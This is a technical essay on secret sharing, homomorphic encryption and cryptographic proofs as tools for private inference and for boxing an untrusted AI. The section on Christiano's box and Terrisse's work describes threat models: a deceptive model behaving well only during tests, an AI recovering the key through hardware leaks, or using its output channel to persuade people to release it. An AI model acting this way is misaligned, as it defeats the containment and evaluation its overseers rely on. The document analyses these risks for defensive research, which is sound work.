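Under homomorphic encryption, one server holds all the data in a form it cannot read. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several servers each hold a random-looking piece of the data and compute on the pieces together. Each server does ordinary integer arithmetic on its piece, which is fast. Most of the overhead comes from the messages the servers have to exchange.

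### Secret sharing by example

Suppose a client wants two servers, A and B, to calculate with x = 7 and y = 5 without learning either number. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. The client picks a random number, 62, as A's share of x and gives B 45, because 62 + 45 = 107. It splits y into 81 and 24 in the same way. A can't work out x from 62, since B's share could be any number from 0 to 99.

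To add the secrets, each server adds its own shares. A gets 43 and B gets 69, which sum to 112, or 12 modulo 100. To multiply x by a public number, each server multiplies its share of x by that number. If the number is 3, they get 86 and 35, which sum to 121, or 21 modulo 100. The servers don't need to exchange messages for either operation.

Multiplying x by y is harder, because (62 + 45) × (81 + 24) includes products such as 62 × 24, whose factors are on different servers. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Someone prepares the triple in advance and splits it between the servers.

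| | Server A | Server B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| y | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| a | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| b | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| c = ab | 83 | 77 | 60 |
| d = x − a | 51 | 26 | 77 |
| e = y − b | 31 | 62 | 93 |
| xy | 17 | 18 | 35 |

The servers send each other their shares of d and e, so both have d = 77 and e = 93. These values reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and neither server knows them. Since xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e, each server can calculate its share of the product from its shares of a, b and c, with only A adding d·e. The multiplication takes one exchange of messages. Each triple can be used only once, because if the servers used the same a for another secret, the difference between the two values of d would reveal the difference between the two secrets.

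### Cheap matrices and expensive comparisons

A language model's linear layers multiply a matrix of data by a matrix of weights. If the weights are public, the servers can do this without exchanging messages, as with the tripling above. If the weights are secret too, the servers need one exchange for the whole matrix product. Multiplying a 128 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 one takes 2.1 billion multiplications, but each server sends only one masked number for every entry in the two matrices, which is about 17 million numbers, or 140 MB at eight bytes each.

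Nonlinear functions take a lot of work to compute because they usually involve comparisons. In the example, neither server can determine from its own share whether x is greater than 50, because the answer depends on both shares and on whether their sum passes 100. The servers have to compute the answer jointly from the binary digits, in a series of steps, many of which need the result of an earlier one.

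*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how several servers jointly compute GELU, a simple curve that BERT and GPT-2 apply to each number in the feed-forward step. The servers make three comparisons, calculate four powers of the input, evaluate two polynomials, and use the comparison results to select the right piece of the curve. For softmax, they first have to find the largest score, which takes more comparisons. The rest resembles the CKKS version, with repeated squaring for the exponential and rescaling after multiplications.

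The matrix products that take up most of the running time in a plaintext model can therefore become the smaller part of it when the computation is split. *SecONNds* (2025) reports timings for three two-party systems on SqueezeNet, a small image network. Two of them each spent 140 seconds on comparisons, compared with 70 and 34 seconds on convolutions, the linear part of the network. The third spent about 60 seconds on comparisons and 17 on convolutions.

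A newer technique, function secret sharing, reduces the number of messages. A dealer gives each server a key for one comparison. The servers reveal a masked version of the input, and each uses its key to calculate a share of the answer on its own. The keys are large, and the servers can use them only once.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses this technique on two servers with one GPU each. It processes 128 tokens with BERT-base in 1.15 seconds, compared with 1.61 seconds on the same machine for SIGMA, the previous best system of this kind. Nonlinear functions and rescaling took 56% of SIGMA's time and still take 42% of FuseFSS's.

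Those times assume an almost ideal connection. Ma and colleagues project that the same calculation would take 3.36 seconds over a local network with 1 GB/s of bandwidth and a delay of 0.5 milliseconds, and 9.94 seconds with 400 MB/s and a delay of 4 milliseconds. More bandwidth would speed up the data transfer, but neither it nor faster GPUs would reduce the delay, which recurs with every round of messages.

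### Measured times for language models

Dong and colleagues were the first to run a 7-billion-weight model under MPC, in 2023. They used three CPU servers with a 20 Gbit/s connection and kept both the weights and the prompt secret. With an eight-token prompt, LLaMA-7B took 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of traffic to produce the first token, and another 164 seconds to produce the second.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for encrypted inference. The table combines its figures for larger models with a result from Ma and colleagues. PUMA is Dong and colleagues' system, and BumbleBee combines homomorphic encryption with MPC.

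| System | Weights in the model | Parties | Time | Data exchanged | Single-use keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | 7 billion | 3 | 164 s per later token | 2.1 GB | none |
| SIGMA, 2024 | 7–13 billion | 2 and a dealer | 23–38 s per pass | 12–19 GB | 255–419 GB |
| BumbleBee, 2025 | 7–13 billion class | 2 | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | none |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026, GPT-2 | 124 million | 2 and a dealer | 1.07 s per pass | 0.78 GB | 11.9 GB |

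PUMA and BumbleBee ran on CPUs and the other two on GPUs, so the table is not a ranking. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their review and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable.

SIGMA's times exclude key delivery. Over a 9.4 Gbit/s network, 419 GB of keys would take about six minutes to arrive, almost ten times as long as the calculation. A dealer can send keys ahead of time, but every request needs a new set, so a busy service would still have to pay for the traffic.

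No conventional system in the review has run a model with more than 13 billion weights since 2024. For a model with 70 billion, Das and colleagues project that SIGMA's method would need about 115 seconds, 58 GB of messages and 1.4 TB of keys per token. Sending the 58 GB alone would take 77 minutes on an ordinary 100 Mbit/s connection. PUMA's method would take about 27 minutes per token and BumbleBee's 2.3 hours. Das and colleagues put the overall slowdown at three to five orders of magnitude. They compare against unencrypted computation at tens of milliseconds per token, which is roughly the speed of a single request handled alone, so k would be higher against a service that batches requests.

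The overhead factor k is much lower for BERT-base. Two GPUs run for 1.15 seconds each, and generating the keys takes another 1.08 seconds. If key generation occupies one GPU, the total is about 3.4 GPU-seconds. *EncFormer* (2026) gives a plaintext time of 4.5 milliseconds on an A100, and Jayashankar and colleagues' figure was 7 milliseconds. These times imply k ≈ 500 to 750, not counting the network. On the slower of the two projected connections, k rises to between 3,000 and 4,700 if the GPUs sit idle while they wait for messages. An operator could reduce k by having the GPUs process other requests during the wait.

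### What the parties must not do

In the two-server example, A and B can read everything if they combine their shares. A dealer that colludes with one server can do the same, because the dealer knows the random masks. PUMA avoids the need for a dealer by splitting each secret into three shares and giving each server two of them. This protects against one dishonest server, but any two can reconstruct the secret.

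Adding parties helps if most of them remain independent. A group with an honest majority can compute any function without relying on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The secrecy holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, unless half or more of the parties pool what they know.

Most systems also assume that every party follows the protocol. Of the 62 systems in the review by Das and colleagues, 55 make this "semi-honest" assumption and only four protect against parties that deviate. In the basic scheme, if server A reported 18 instead of 17 as its share of xy, the result would be 36 and nobody would notice.

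A common defence attaches a secret authentication tag to every shared value. A server that changes its share cannot change the tag to match, so the final check fails. The servers have to calculate with the tags as well as the values and check that the prepared triples are correct. This can easily double the work, and Das and colleagues describe the overhead as substantial. The times above are all for semi-honest parties.

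The assumption that the parties won't collude is easier to accept for some safety tests than for a commercial service. A developer and an outside evaluator could each run one server, keeping the weights secret from the evaluator and the test questions secret from the developer. Each would have a good reason not to share its data with the other. They would still need a dealer they both trust, or a slower protocol without one.

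The semi-honest assumption is harder to defend here, because a developer whose model might fail the evaluation has a motive to cheat. Even the stronger protocols would not stop the developer from entering a safer model's weights. They guarantee a correct calculation on whatever the parties enter, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that the weights come from the right model.

MPC also lets the servers filter for misuse without reading the conversation. They could run a classifier on the prompt while it remains split among them and reveal only whether to block it. An operator cannot do this under single-key homomorphic encryption. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make monitoring harder, and they suggest access controls, rate limits and checks on outputs where a service reveals them.

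### Threshold decryption

Several parties can also share control over a decryption key without sharing the whole computation. In threshold decryption, any m of n key-holders can decrypt a message together, but fewer than m cannot.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. To share the secret 7 among three people, a dealer chooses a line with height 7 at position 0 and a random slope, say 4. The line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19, and each person receives one of them. Any two people can draw the line and read the secret at position 0. One person alone cannot, because a line through their point could have any height at position 0. Real systems use arithmetic modulo a prime. To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola, and to require m people, a polynomial of degree m − 1.

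For homomorphic encryption, the shared secret is the key s, and decrypting a ciphertext (a, b) requires a·s. Each key-holder multiplies a by their share of s, adds a little noise to hide the share, and publishes the result. Anyone can combine m of these results into a·s and recover the message. If the holders also generate the key jointly, it never exists in one place.

Splitting the decryption key among several holders adds very little compute. Each holder does roughly one polynomial multiplication per ciphertext at the end of a calculation that may have needed thousands of bootstraps. The choice of m, the number of holders needed to decrypt, matters far more. If m is three and there are five holders, any three can decrypt the result over the objections of the other two, and any three can block decryption by refusing to take part. Any three can also decrypt anything else under the same key,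 including model weights that have not yet passed a safety test.

### Does MPC make a cryptographic box slower or faster?

People who discuss containing AI by encryption make two claims about MPC that seem contradictory but concern different designs. One is that MPC multiplies the overhead of FHE by another 100 or more, and the other is that MPC is orders of magnitude faster than FHE.

The first claim applies to a design in which several parties use MPC to carry out the FHE calculation itself. A factor of 100 is plausible because MPC's overhead on BERT-base is a factor of several hundred, but none of the systems above provides a measurement of this design. The design is mostly unnecessary. The ciphertexts are already unreadable, so one server can do the whole calculation, and the parties need to cooperate only to create the key and to decrypt. If they don't trust that server, each can repeat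 the calculation and compare the resulting ciphertexts, because homomorphic operations are deterministic. With three parties, this triples the compute.

The nearest measured combination uses FHE for the matrix products and MPC for the nonlinear functions. *EncFormer* runs BERT-base this way in about 135 seconds on an A100, about 30,000 times slower than plaintext. The best pure FHE result, from You and colleagues, is 24.6 seconds on the same type of card. The combination is about five times slower, although much of that difference may come from the software.

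The second claim is about replacing FHE with MPC. The forum post *a solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly ai* supports it with an implementation of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The program runs only three times slower under MPC than without it, but all three parties' shares were on one computer, so the test had no network delay.

The post recommends putting the computers at least a kilometre apart so that shares cannot leak between them, and notes that distance slows the protocol. In its test of a simpler grid, Rule 110, a single computer ran about 4,000 steps per second. With computers on opposite sides of the Earth, the three-party version could not exceed 20 steps per second, because each step needs at least one exchange of messages and a signal takes about 0.05 seconds to travel that far. At one kilometre, the signal's travel time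 would hardly matter, though network equipment would add some delay.

For language models, the advantage of MPC over FHE depends heavily on the FHE system. *MOAI* takes 2.36 minutes of GPU time per BERT input, more than 100 times as long as the 1.15 seconds for the MPC system of Ma and colleagues. The FHE system of You and colleagues takes 15.0 seconds on an H100, which reduces the advantage to a factor of 13. On the slower projected network, the factor is only 1.5, and that excludes the additional 34 seconds it would take to deliver 13.7 GB of keys for each input.

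For models the size of Llama, MPC's speed advantage over FHE may have disappeared. SIGMA's fastest pass in the 7–13 billion parameter range takes 23 seconds, not counting key delivery, while the FHE system from You and colleagues processes a Llama-3-8B prompt in 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. For generated text, the latest FHE claims are about a second per token or less, compared with 164 seconds for PUMA. Much of that gap comes from comparing modern GPUs with 2023 CPUs, so a current MPC system on the same hardware might do much better.

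MPC probably has a larger advantage in a real box, where the weights must be secret too. PUMA's times are already for secret weights, and a matrix product still takes only one exchange. The FHE times are for readable weights, so FHE in a box would take at least that long. A developer with several sites that are connected by fast private lines and that nobody could compromise together would therefore have good reason to prefer MPC.

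## Training and testing a whole AI under encryption

The systems described so far use encryption or secret sharing to protect a user's prompt and sometimes the model's weights. A cryptographic box would keep the entire AI encrypted until it passes a test. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, worked out the idea for developers who want to use an AI they have designed but do not trust. In his example, they ask it to design a second AI that is safe.

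### Christiano's box

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developers create a public key and a secret key. They encrypt the AI's program and all the data it will need, and keep the secret key away from the machines that will run it.
2. A computer runs the encrypted AI using only the public key. The AI can write a result, such as the code of a second AI, to an output channel that is also encrypted.
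3. The developers delete the first AI.
4. A checker, which also runs under encryption, examines the result. The key-holder decrypts one bit of its report: pass or fail.
5. If the result fails, nobody decrypts anything else. If it passes, the developers run the second AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

If the encrypted AI could noticeably affect the computer it runs on, an observer could distinguish it from an encrypted harmless program, and so learn something about the encrypted data without the key. FHE is designed to make that infeasible, so if the encryption is secure, running the AI has no detectable effect.

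The argument does not cover the hardware that uses the secret key. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that a machine using a theoretically unbreakable cipher caused spikes on an oscilloscope across the room that revealed the message. Christiano worried that a powerful AI could recover the key from similar leaks. He suggested decrypting on a quantum computer or, for a full proof, destroying the key. Releasing the final message without the key would require a new cryptographic tool.

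The box also limits how much information gets out. A pass-or-fail result is one bit. If a question has 1,000 correct answers, the AI's choice among them conveys about ten bits, so Christiano preferred questions with a single correct answer. The version in *FHE can't save us* releases far more because it decrypts the model itself, which contains 128 billion bits if it has 8 billion 16-bit weights. After that, the box no longer protects anyone, and safety depends on how good the test was.

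Christiano assumed that researchers would have a definition of safe behaviour precise enough for a program to verify. One commenter thought it very unlikely that anyone could verify an AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one directly. Christiano replied that the AI could supply a proof along with its design, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The researchers would still need a formal language that can define "safe", and he conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem.

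No such language exists for today's neural networks, so in practice the checker would be a set of automated tests. *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI*, an earlier version of *FHE can't save us*, acknowledges that a deceptive model could pass by behaving well during the tests. It proposes to fix this by making the AI produce a verifiably safe copy of itself, but that again requires the formal definition.

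Christiano was fairly optimistic about the overhead, guessing in the comments that with better encryption a box might run "10x as slow, running on 20x as many processors", or k = 200. He also considered homomorphic encryption more powerful than necessary and expected cryptographers to find a method that needs less compute if they worked on containment directly. Sixteen years later, the lowest overhead for processing a language model's encrypted prompt is still at least 15 times his guess, even with the weights left unencrypted.

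Lysandre Terrisse has worked on such a box since 2023. The original plan used a quantum encryption scheme that was meant to keep data secret even against unlimited computing power, with at most a threefold slowdown. But the scheme was flawed, as Terrisse recounts in *a solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly ai*. One of its basic operations flips a target bit if a control bit is 1. Anyone could apply this operation to a ciphertext, see whether the ciphertext changed, and so learn the control bit. A repair covered only some of the operations a general program needs, and Terrisse switched to MPC.

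Terrisse estimates a chance of about 5% that even a provably secret box would contain a superintelligence. Terrisse is particularly concerned about the output channel, because its 65,536 bits can carry 8,192 characters of text, which Terrisse considers more than enough to talk someone into opening the box.

### Checking a published cost estimate

*FHE can't save us* argues that a cryptographic box would take too much compute to be practical. Both versions of the post put the overhead of FHE at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and a longer working draft lowers the bottom of that range to 100. The published range is about right for language models, but the draft's lower bound is too low. The overheads worked out earlier were 3,000 to 10,000 times for prompts and 50,000 to 100,000 times for generated text. The specific evidence in the post and the draft is much less reliable than the range itself.

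The post says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds. *Benchmarks*, from the FHE software company Zama, lists 211 milliseconds on a server CPU, so the post's figure is about 43 times too high. An older Zama table appears to list 333 milliseconds for 32-bit numbers and 8.85 seconds for 256-bit ones, so the post's figure may come from the wrong column. Accelerators are faster than CPUs. For a 64-bit multiplication, *Let's Talk*, by Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues, reports 363 milliseconds on CPUs, 32.8 milliseconds on a system with eight H100s, and 122 milliseconds on one with an AMD card.

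Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to the overhead for neural networks. An ordinary processor multiplies two integers in about a nanosecond, so 211 milliseconds would mean a slowdown of roughly 200 million times, far above the post's upper bound. The mismatch arises because Zama's software uses TFHE, a type of encryption that splits an integer into blocks of a few bits and refreshes them separately. TFHE suits exact logic and comparisons, but Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Accelerating TFHE*, still call multiplication a significant bottleneck.

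Most encrypted language models use CKKS instead. Jayashankar and colleagues' 19.5-millisecond bootstrap takes about 0.6 microseconds per number if all the ciphertext's slots are full. The two schemes differ in precision and the timings come from different hardware, but the gap is large enough to show that the time for a single integer operation is the wrong unit for measuring a language model's compute.

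The draft also uses MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, to estimate the overhead of encryption. A 2019 encrypted system took 1.8 seconds to classify one image. The author's laptop classified 10,000 unencrypted images in 9.1 seconds, or 0.91 milliseconds each, so the encrypted system took about 1,978 times as long per image.

This comparison has several problems, some of which make the ratio too high and others too low. The plaintext images were processed in bulk and the encrypted image alone, although CKKS-style packing can process many images together, so the comparison overstates the overhead of encryption. A laptop is also a weak baseline. Jayashankar and colleagues' plaintext Llama run was 50 times faster on an H100 than on a CPU, and a similar factor here would raise the ratio to about 100,000. But the same group measured a ratio of only 210 for a small image network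 with both versions on an H100. The draft's author admits that the comparison is far from perfect, and the ratio is close to the measured overhead of Llama prompts largely by luck.

The two versions of the post also differ on future hardware. *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI* suggests that a breakthrough could reduce the overhead to between 10 times and nothing, while the current version puts the best case at 10 to 100 times. The later figure is more plausible but still optimistic. Both versions say that encryption increases the amount of data by two or three orders of magnitude, which agrees with the factor of about 360 for a full-size CKKS ciphertext. A chip that has to move 360 times as much data can't easily keep the overhead to 10 times. However, ciphertexts shrink as they lose levels, so 360 isn't a strict lower limit on the overhead.

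### Why the cost does not grow exponentially

The post's most consequential error is its estimate that FHE, including bootstrapping, runs in O(λ⁴·2ᴸ) time. Here λ is the security parameter, typically about 128, and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another. If this formula were right, each additional sequential operation would double the running time.

Llama-3-8B shows that the compute cost can't double with each successive multiplication, as the formula implies. The main part of Park and colleagues' softmax uses 8 levels in each of the model's 32 layers, which makes at least 256 multiplications in a row and would multiply the cost by at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Jayashankar and colleagues' full encrypted run took 370 seconds on one GPU. O-notation leaves out constant factors, but no constant could make the formula fit, because the last 16 layers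 would still multiply the cost by at least 2¹²⁸.

The working draft also contradicts the formula. Its table gives a polynomial cost for each operation, including bootstrapping, so L operations in a row cost at most L times as much as the most expensive one. The factor 2ᴸ appears only in the table's last row, for the overall cost, and does not follow from the rows above it.

If an encryption scheme has no way to control its errors, the length of the numbers it uses can grow exponentially with the number of successive multiplications. Every ciphertext contains a small random error, and in some early schemes each multiplication roughly squared it. An error of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, and reaches 10 to the power 2ᴸ after L multiplications. The ciphertext has to use numbers large enough to keep the message distinguishable from the error, so after 20 multiplications these numbers would need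 more than a million digits.

The draft attributes much of the exponential to bootstrapping, but bootstrapping is what prevents it. The server refreshes a ciphertext before the error becomes too large and then carries on as if the calculation had just begun. If a program has N operations costing c each, and the server needs a bootstrap costing b after every r operations, the total is

N · (c + b/r).

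A network with twice as many layers has twice as many operations and costs about twice as much.

*(Leveled) Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping* (Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan, 2012) describes one scheme that only rescales its ciphertexts and another that also bootstraps them. The computation per operation grows roughly with L³ in the first scheme, where L is the circuit depth, but does not depend on L in the second.

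Gentry, Halevi and Smart (2012) reduced the computation further in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Polylog Overhead* by packing many values into each ciphertext, so that one bootstrap refreshes all of them. For programs with enough parallel work, such as neural networks, N operations take time N · polylog(λ), where polylog(λ) is a fixed power of log λ. If λ doubles from 128 to 256, its base-2 logarithm rises only from 7 to 8, while λ⁴ increases 16-fold.

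A polylogarithmic overhead can still be very large. If the logarithm is 7, its fourth power is 2,401, and the notation omits a constant factor. The result describes how the overhead grows, so it is consistent with a measured overhead of 10,000.

Zama's timings fit this account. Multiplying two small encrypted numbers takes 12.3 milliseconds and a bootstrap takes 12.9, so the bootstrap takes up nearly all of the multiplication time. The software bootstraps after every operation, so the timing stays the same throughout a program, and a thousand such multiplications in a row should take about 12 seconds. Any faster bootstrap therefore speeds up the whole program, and Alves, Barbakadze and colleagues, in *Sub Millisecond TFHE Bootstrapping on GPU*, report one that takes less than a millisecond.

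Under the post's formula, a computer twice as fast could handle only one more sequential operation, so no realistic progress would help. With linear growth, it can handle a network twice as deep. You et al.'s software ran encrypted BERT 24 times faster than THOR's published time, a gain that would mean almost nothing if the overhead grew exponentially. The post's conclusion that nobody can afford to train a frontier model under encryption still holds, because it requires only an overhead in the thousands. But the post has not shown that such training will always be unaffordable.

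### How far encrypted training has got

Training is harder to encrypt than inference. After the forward pass, the computer works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affected the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It then updates the weights. If the training data is encrypted, the weights become encrypted at the first update, even if they started out public. Every later matrix product multiplies two ciphertexts, a slower kind of multiplication that existing encrypted Llama systems mostly avoid.

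Developers also can't watch the run. They normally monitor the loss, a measure of the model's error, and restart from an earlier point if it suddenly rises. They could decrypt the loss occasionally, but releasing a 16-bit value every 1,000 steps would reveal 1,600 bits over 100,000 steps, which is small but more than the single bit in Christiano's scheme. The polynomial approximations add another risk, because the range of values inside a network shifts during training, and a value outside the expected range could ruin the run without anyone noticing.

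Published work has trained far fewer weights under encryption than a frontier model has. *HETAL* (Lee et al., 2023) trained only a classifier's final layer, which has a few thousand weights, on features that an existing model had extracted in plaintext. Training took 567 to 3,442 seconds, depending on the dataset. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho et al., 2024) fine-tuned a two-layer BERT-style model under CKKS. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and replaced softmax with a function that is easier to compute under encryption.

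Frery and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025). Their server computes the large matrix products on encrypted data, while the data owner's computer takes part throughout training. This works for privacy, but it would not work for a box, because someone outside the encryption would constantly be reading intermediate results. None of these projects trained a language model from scratch under encryption.

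### The cost of a frontier run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). The table multiplies this by several overhead factors. It assumes that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, and costs $2 per hour. FHE mostly uses integer arithmetic, so the second column shows how much ordinary training the same GPUs could do in the same time.

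| Overhead factor | FLOP equivalent | Time on 200,000 H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plaintext) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 72 days | $0.7 billion |
| 100 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 years | $69 billion |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 200 years | $690 billion |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2,000 years | $6.9 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10³² | 200,000 years | $690 trillion |

The row for 10,000 is probably the closest to current technology, though it may well be too low. Training resembles the prompt stage of inference because it processes many tokens at once, which keeps the ciphertext slots full. The measured overhead for prompts is a factor of just under 10,000 compared with a well-utilized GPU, but the weights in that measurement were not encrypted. At the top of the post's range, the training run would cost several years of the world's economic output.

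At k = 10,000, an encrypted training run that used Grok 4's whole compute budget would do only 5 × 10²² FLOP of useful work, about a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The resulting model would be far too weak to justify the encryption.

Encryption is even less favourable for mixture-of-experts models, a design that many frontier models use. These models send each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts, chosen according to the token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. If the selection is encrypted, the server would have to run every expert and cancel out the unwanted results, which could mean up to 18 times as much arithmetic. The developer could train a model without experts, but would then lose the savings in computation that experts provide in plaintext.

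Refreshing the weights adds relatively little compute. A trillion weights fill about 31 million ciphertexts. At 19.5 milliseconds each, bootstrapping all of them takes 165 GPU-hours. Doing so 100,000 times takes around 17 million GPU-hours, about 5% of the compute used to train Grok 4 in plaintext. Matrix products and bootstraps on intermediate results account for nearly all of the remaining compute in encrypted training.

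### Encrypting only the tests

A developer could train the model in plaintext and then encrypt the weights for testing. At the 4 to 8 GPU-seconds per token implied by the latest claims, a safety test that generates 10 million tokens with an 8-billion-weight model would take 11,000 to 22,000 GPU-hours, or $22,000 to $44,000. The same test in plaintext would take about 12 minutes on one H100. A model 50 times as large would cost between $1 million and $2 million to test if the cost grew in proportion to its size, and encrypting the weights would add to that. This is expensive for one test, but no longer out of proportion to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

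Encrypting only the test stage also gives much weaker protection than encrypting training as well. By then the model has already run unencrypted throughout its training, which for current models usually includes writing and executing code. Someone could also steal the unencrypted copies of the weights. An isolated computer would protect the test stage using about as much compute as an unencrypted test, but without encryption's mathematical guarantee.

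Testing an AI agent this way would be much harder, because the agent needs a computer to work on. If that computer is outside the box, the agent can act on the world. If it's inside, the server has to simulate an ordinary machine under encryption. A commenter on Christiano's post noted this difficulty in 2010. Encryption hides which memory location a program is using, so in the simplest design the server has to process every location at every step.

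With 500 MB of memory, each instruction has to process 4 billion bits. Zama lists 8.49 milliseconds for one encrypted logic gate. At one gate per bit, a single instruction would take 13 months on one processor, or about two days on 200. Christiano proposed using programs with a more parallel structure. A neural network without mixture-of-experts layers avoids the problem because it uses all its weights in a fixed order, but the operating systems, browsers and compilers that agents use still have it.

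### Who holds the keys

If the cost fell enough to make a box practical, whoever held the secret key and wrote the checker would decide whether anyone could use a very powerful AI. *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI* argues that this concentration of power might be as dangerous as having no containment. Even if the box worked perfectly and the AI were safe, its owners might use it to dominate everyone else.

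Encryption is only partly responsible for the problem, because a company that keeps its model's weights secret already decides who may use it. A box would strengthen that control, since employees and thieves could not copy a readable model. The overhead would concentrate power further, because only the richest companies and governments could run a box at anything like today's costs.

The post proposes using threshold decryption and MPC to divide the key and the computation among several institutions, perhaps from different countries. As the previous section explained, dividing the key alone would be enough and adds very little compute.

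Key-splitting also has technical weaknesses. Each institution publishes a partial decryption, and together these should reveal only the final result. Cho, Kim and Lee describe two efficient attacks that break this guarantee for a scheme Boneh and colleagues published in 2018 (*(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*). A coalition could still split the key, but it would have to choose its scheme carefully.

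The political difficulties are probably greater. The institutions have to agree on the checker before the run begins, and the one that writes it has more influence than its share of the key alone would give it. One option in the working draft is to force all decrypted output into a public channel, to make it harder for key-holders to collude and decrypt the model in secret. But the public would then see everything the AI writes, including anything it wrote to manipulate them.

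The institutions' control depends on what they decrypt as much as on how they divide the key. If they decrypt the model's weights, anyone who receives a copy can use it without asking the others again. Under Christiano's original scheme, the second AI stays encrypted and only its output is decrypted, so the institutions would keep a veto over every message. They would also bear the compute overhead of encrypted inference for as long as they used the AI.

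## Proving that a computation was done as claimed

An evaluator who has tested a model cannot tell from later replies whether the developer still serves that model to the public. A cryptographic proof can show whether it does. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the weights and attaches to each reply a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Peng and colleagues also describe proofs of testing, which certify a reported test score, and proofs of training, which certify that a stated procedure and dataset produced the weights.

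Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists four intended uses. Outside evaluators could confirm that the model they test is the one on offer, operators could detect a compromised server, researchers could show which model carried out a safety analysis, and regulators could require companies to serve only approved models. Attestation could serve much the same purposes with far less compute, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

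A valid proof shows which model produced an output, not whether that model is safe. If the model with the published fingerprint writes instructions for a weapon, the proof will still be valid. Evidence of safety has to come from tests, and the proof can then show that the model in use is the one that was tested.

### From a neural network to a proof

The prover, usually the developer, runs the model on readable data and then does extra work to prove that the result was computed as claimed. Because the model doesn't run on ciphertexts, proofs avoid bootstrapping and most of the other overhead of FHE.

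Proof systems use whole numbers modulo a prime, while GPUs normally use floating-point numbers and round after each step, so the developer has to convert the model first. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) writes each real number as S(q − z), where q is an integer and a layer's numbers typically share the same scale S and offset z. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, the number 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 1,924 at a scale of 0.0001, which the program rounds to 19 at the original scale. The proof also has to cover this rounding.

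*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the prime 2,130,706,433 because any smaller number fits in a 32-bit machine word. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of that prime. A larger sum could exceed it and wrap around, which would let a dishonest prover pass off a wrong total as the right one. Solberg's system therefore limits the size of every intermediate number and includes those limits in the proof.

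Next, the developer commits to the weights. A hash function turns small blocks of encoded weights into short codes, then combines the codes in pairs, repeating until only one is left, the fingerprint. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, so the developer can't swap models later without publishing a new fingerprint. For each request, the prover commits to the model's intermediate results in the same way.

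Matrix multiplication makes up most of the original computation. The usual way to prove it is the sumcheck protocol, which tests a whole matrix product at a few random points. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C, where

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4),
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8),
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The check then goes as follows, leaving out the prime to keep the numbers readable:

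1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5. It merges the two rows of C into one by adding (1 − 3) times the first row to 3 times the second, which gives (91, 106). It merges these two numbers in the same way using 5, and gets −4 × 91 + 5 × 106 = 166.
2. Merging the rows of A with 3 gives (7, 8), and merging the columns of B with 5 gives (10, 12). If C is correct, 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 must also equal 166. In a real model, the verifier would have to read millions of weights to calculate these pairs, so the prover does it.
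3. The prover draws a straight line through each pair. The line 7 + x equals 7 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1, and the line 10 + 2x does the same for 10 and 12. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, g(x) = 70 + 24x + 2x².
4. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 198. The prover now has to show that the two lines equal 11 and 18 at x = 4, since 11 × 18 = 198. Each of these values is a weighted sum of the entries of A or B, so the prover can prove it against the commitment.

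Suppose the prover claims that the last entry of C is 51 instead of 50. The verifier's first result becomes 181. The correct g adds up to 166, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 70 + 39x + 2x². This polynomial passes step 4, but at x = 4 it equals 258, while the committed matrices still give 198. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at two points at most, so the false claim goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points. With a large enough set of numbers to choose from, this almost never happens. Solberg puts the error probability for the whole interactive proof at 2⁻¹⁰³.

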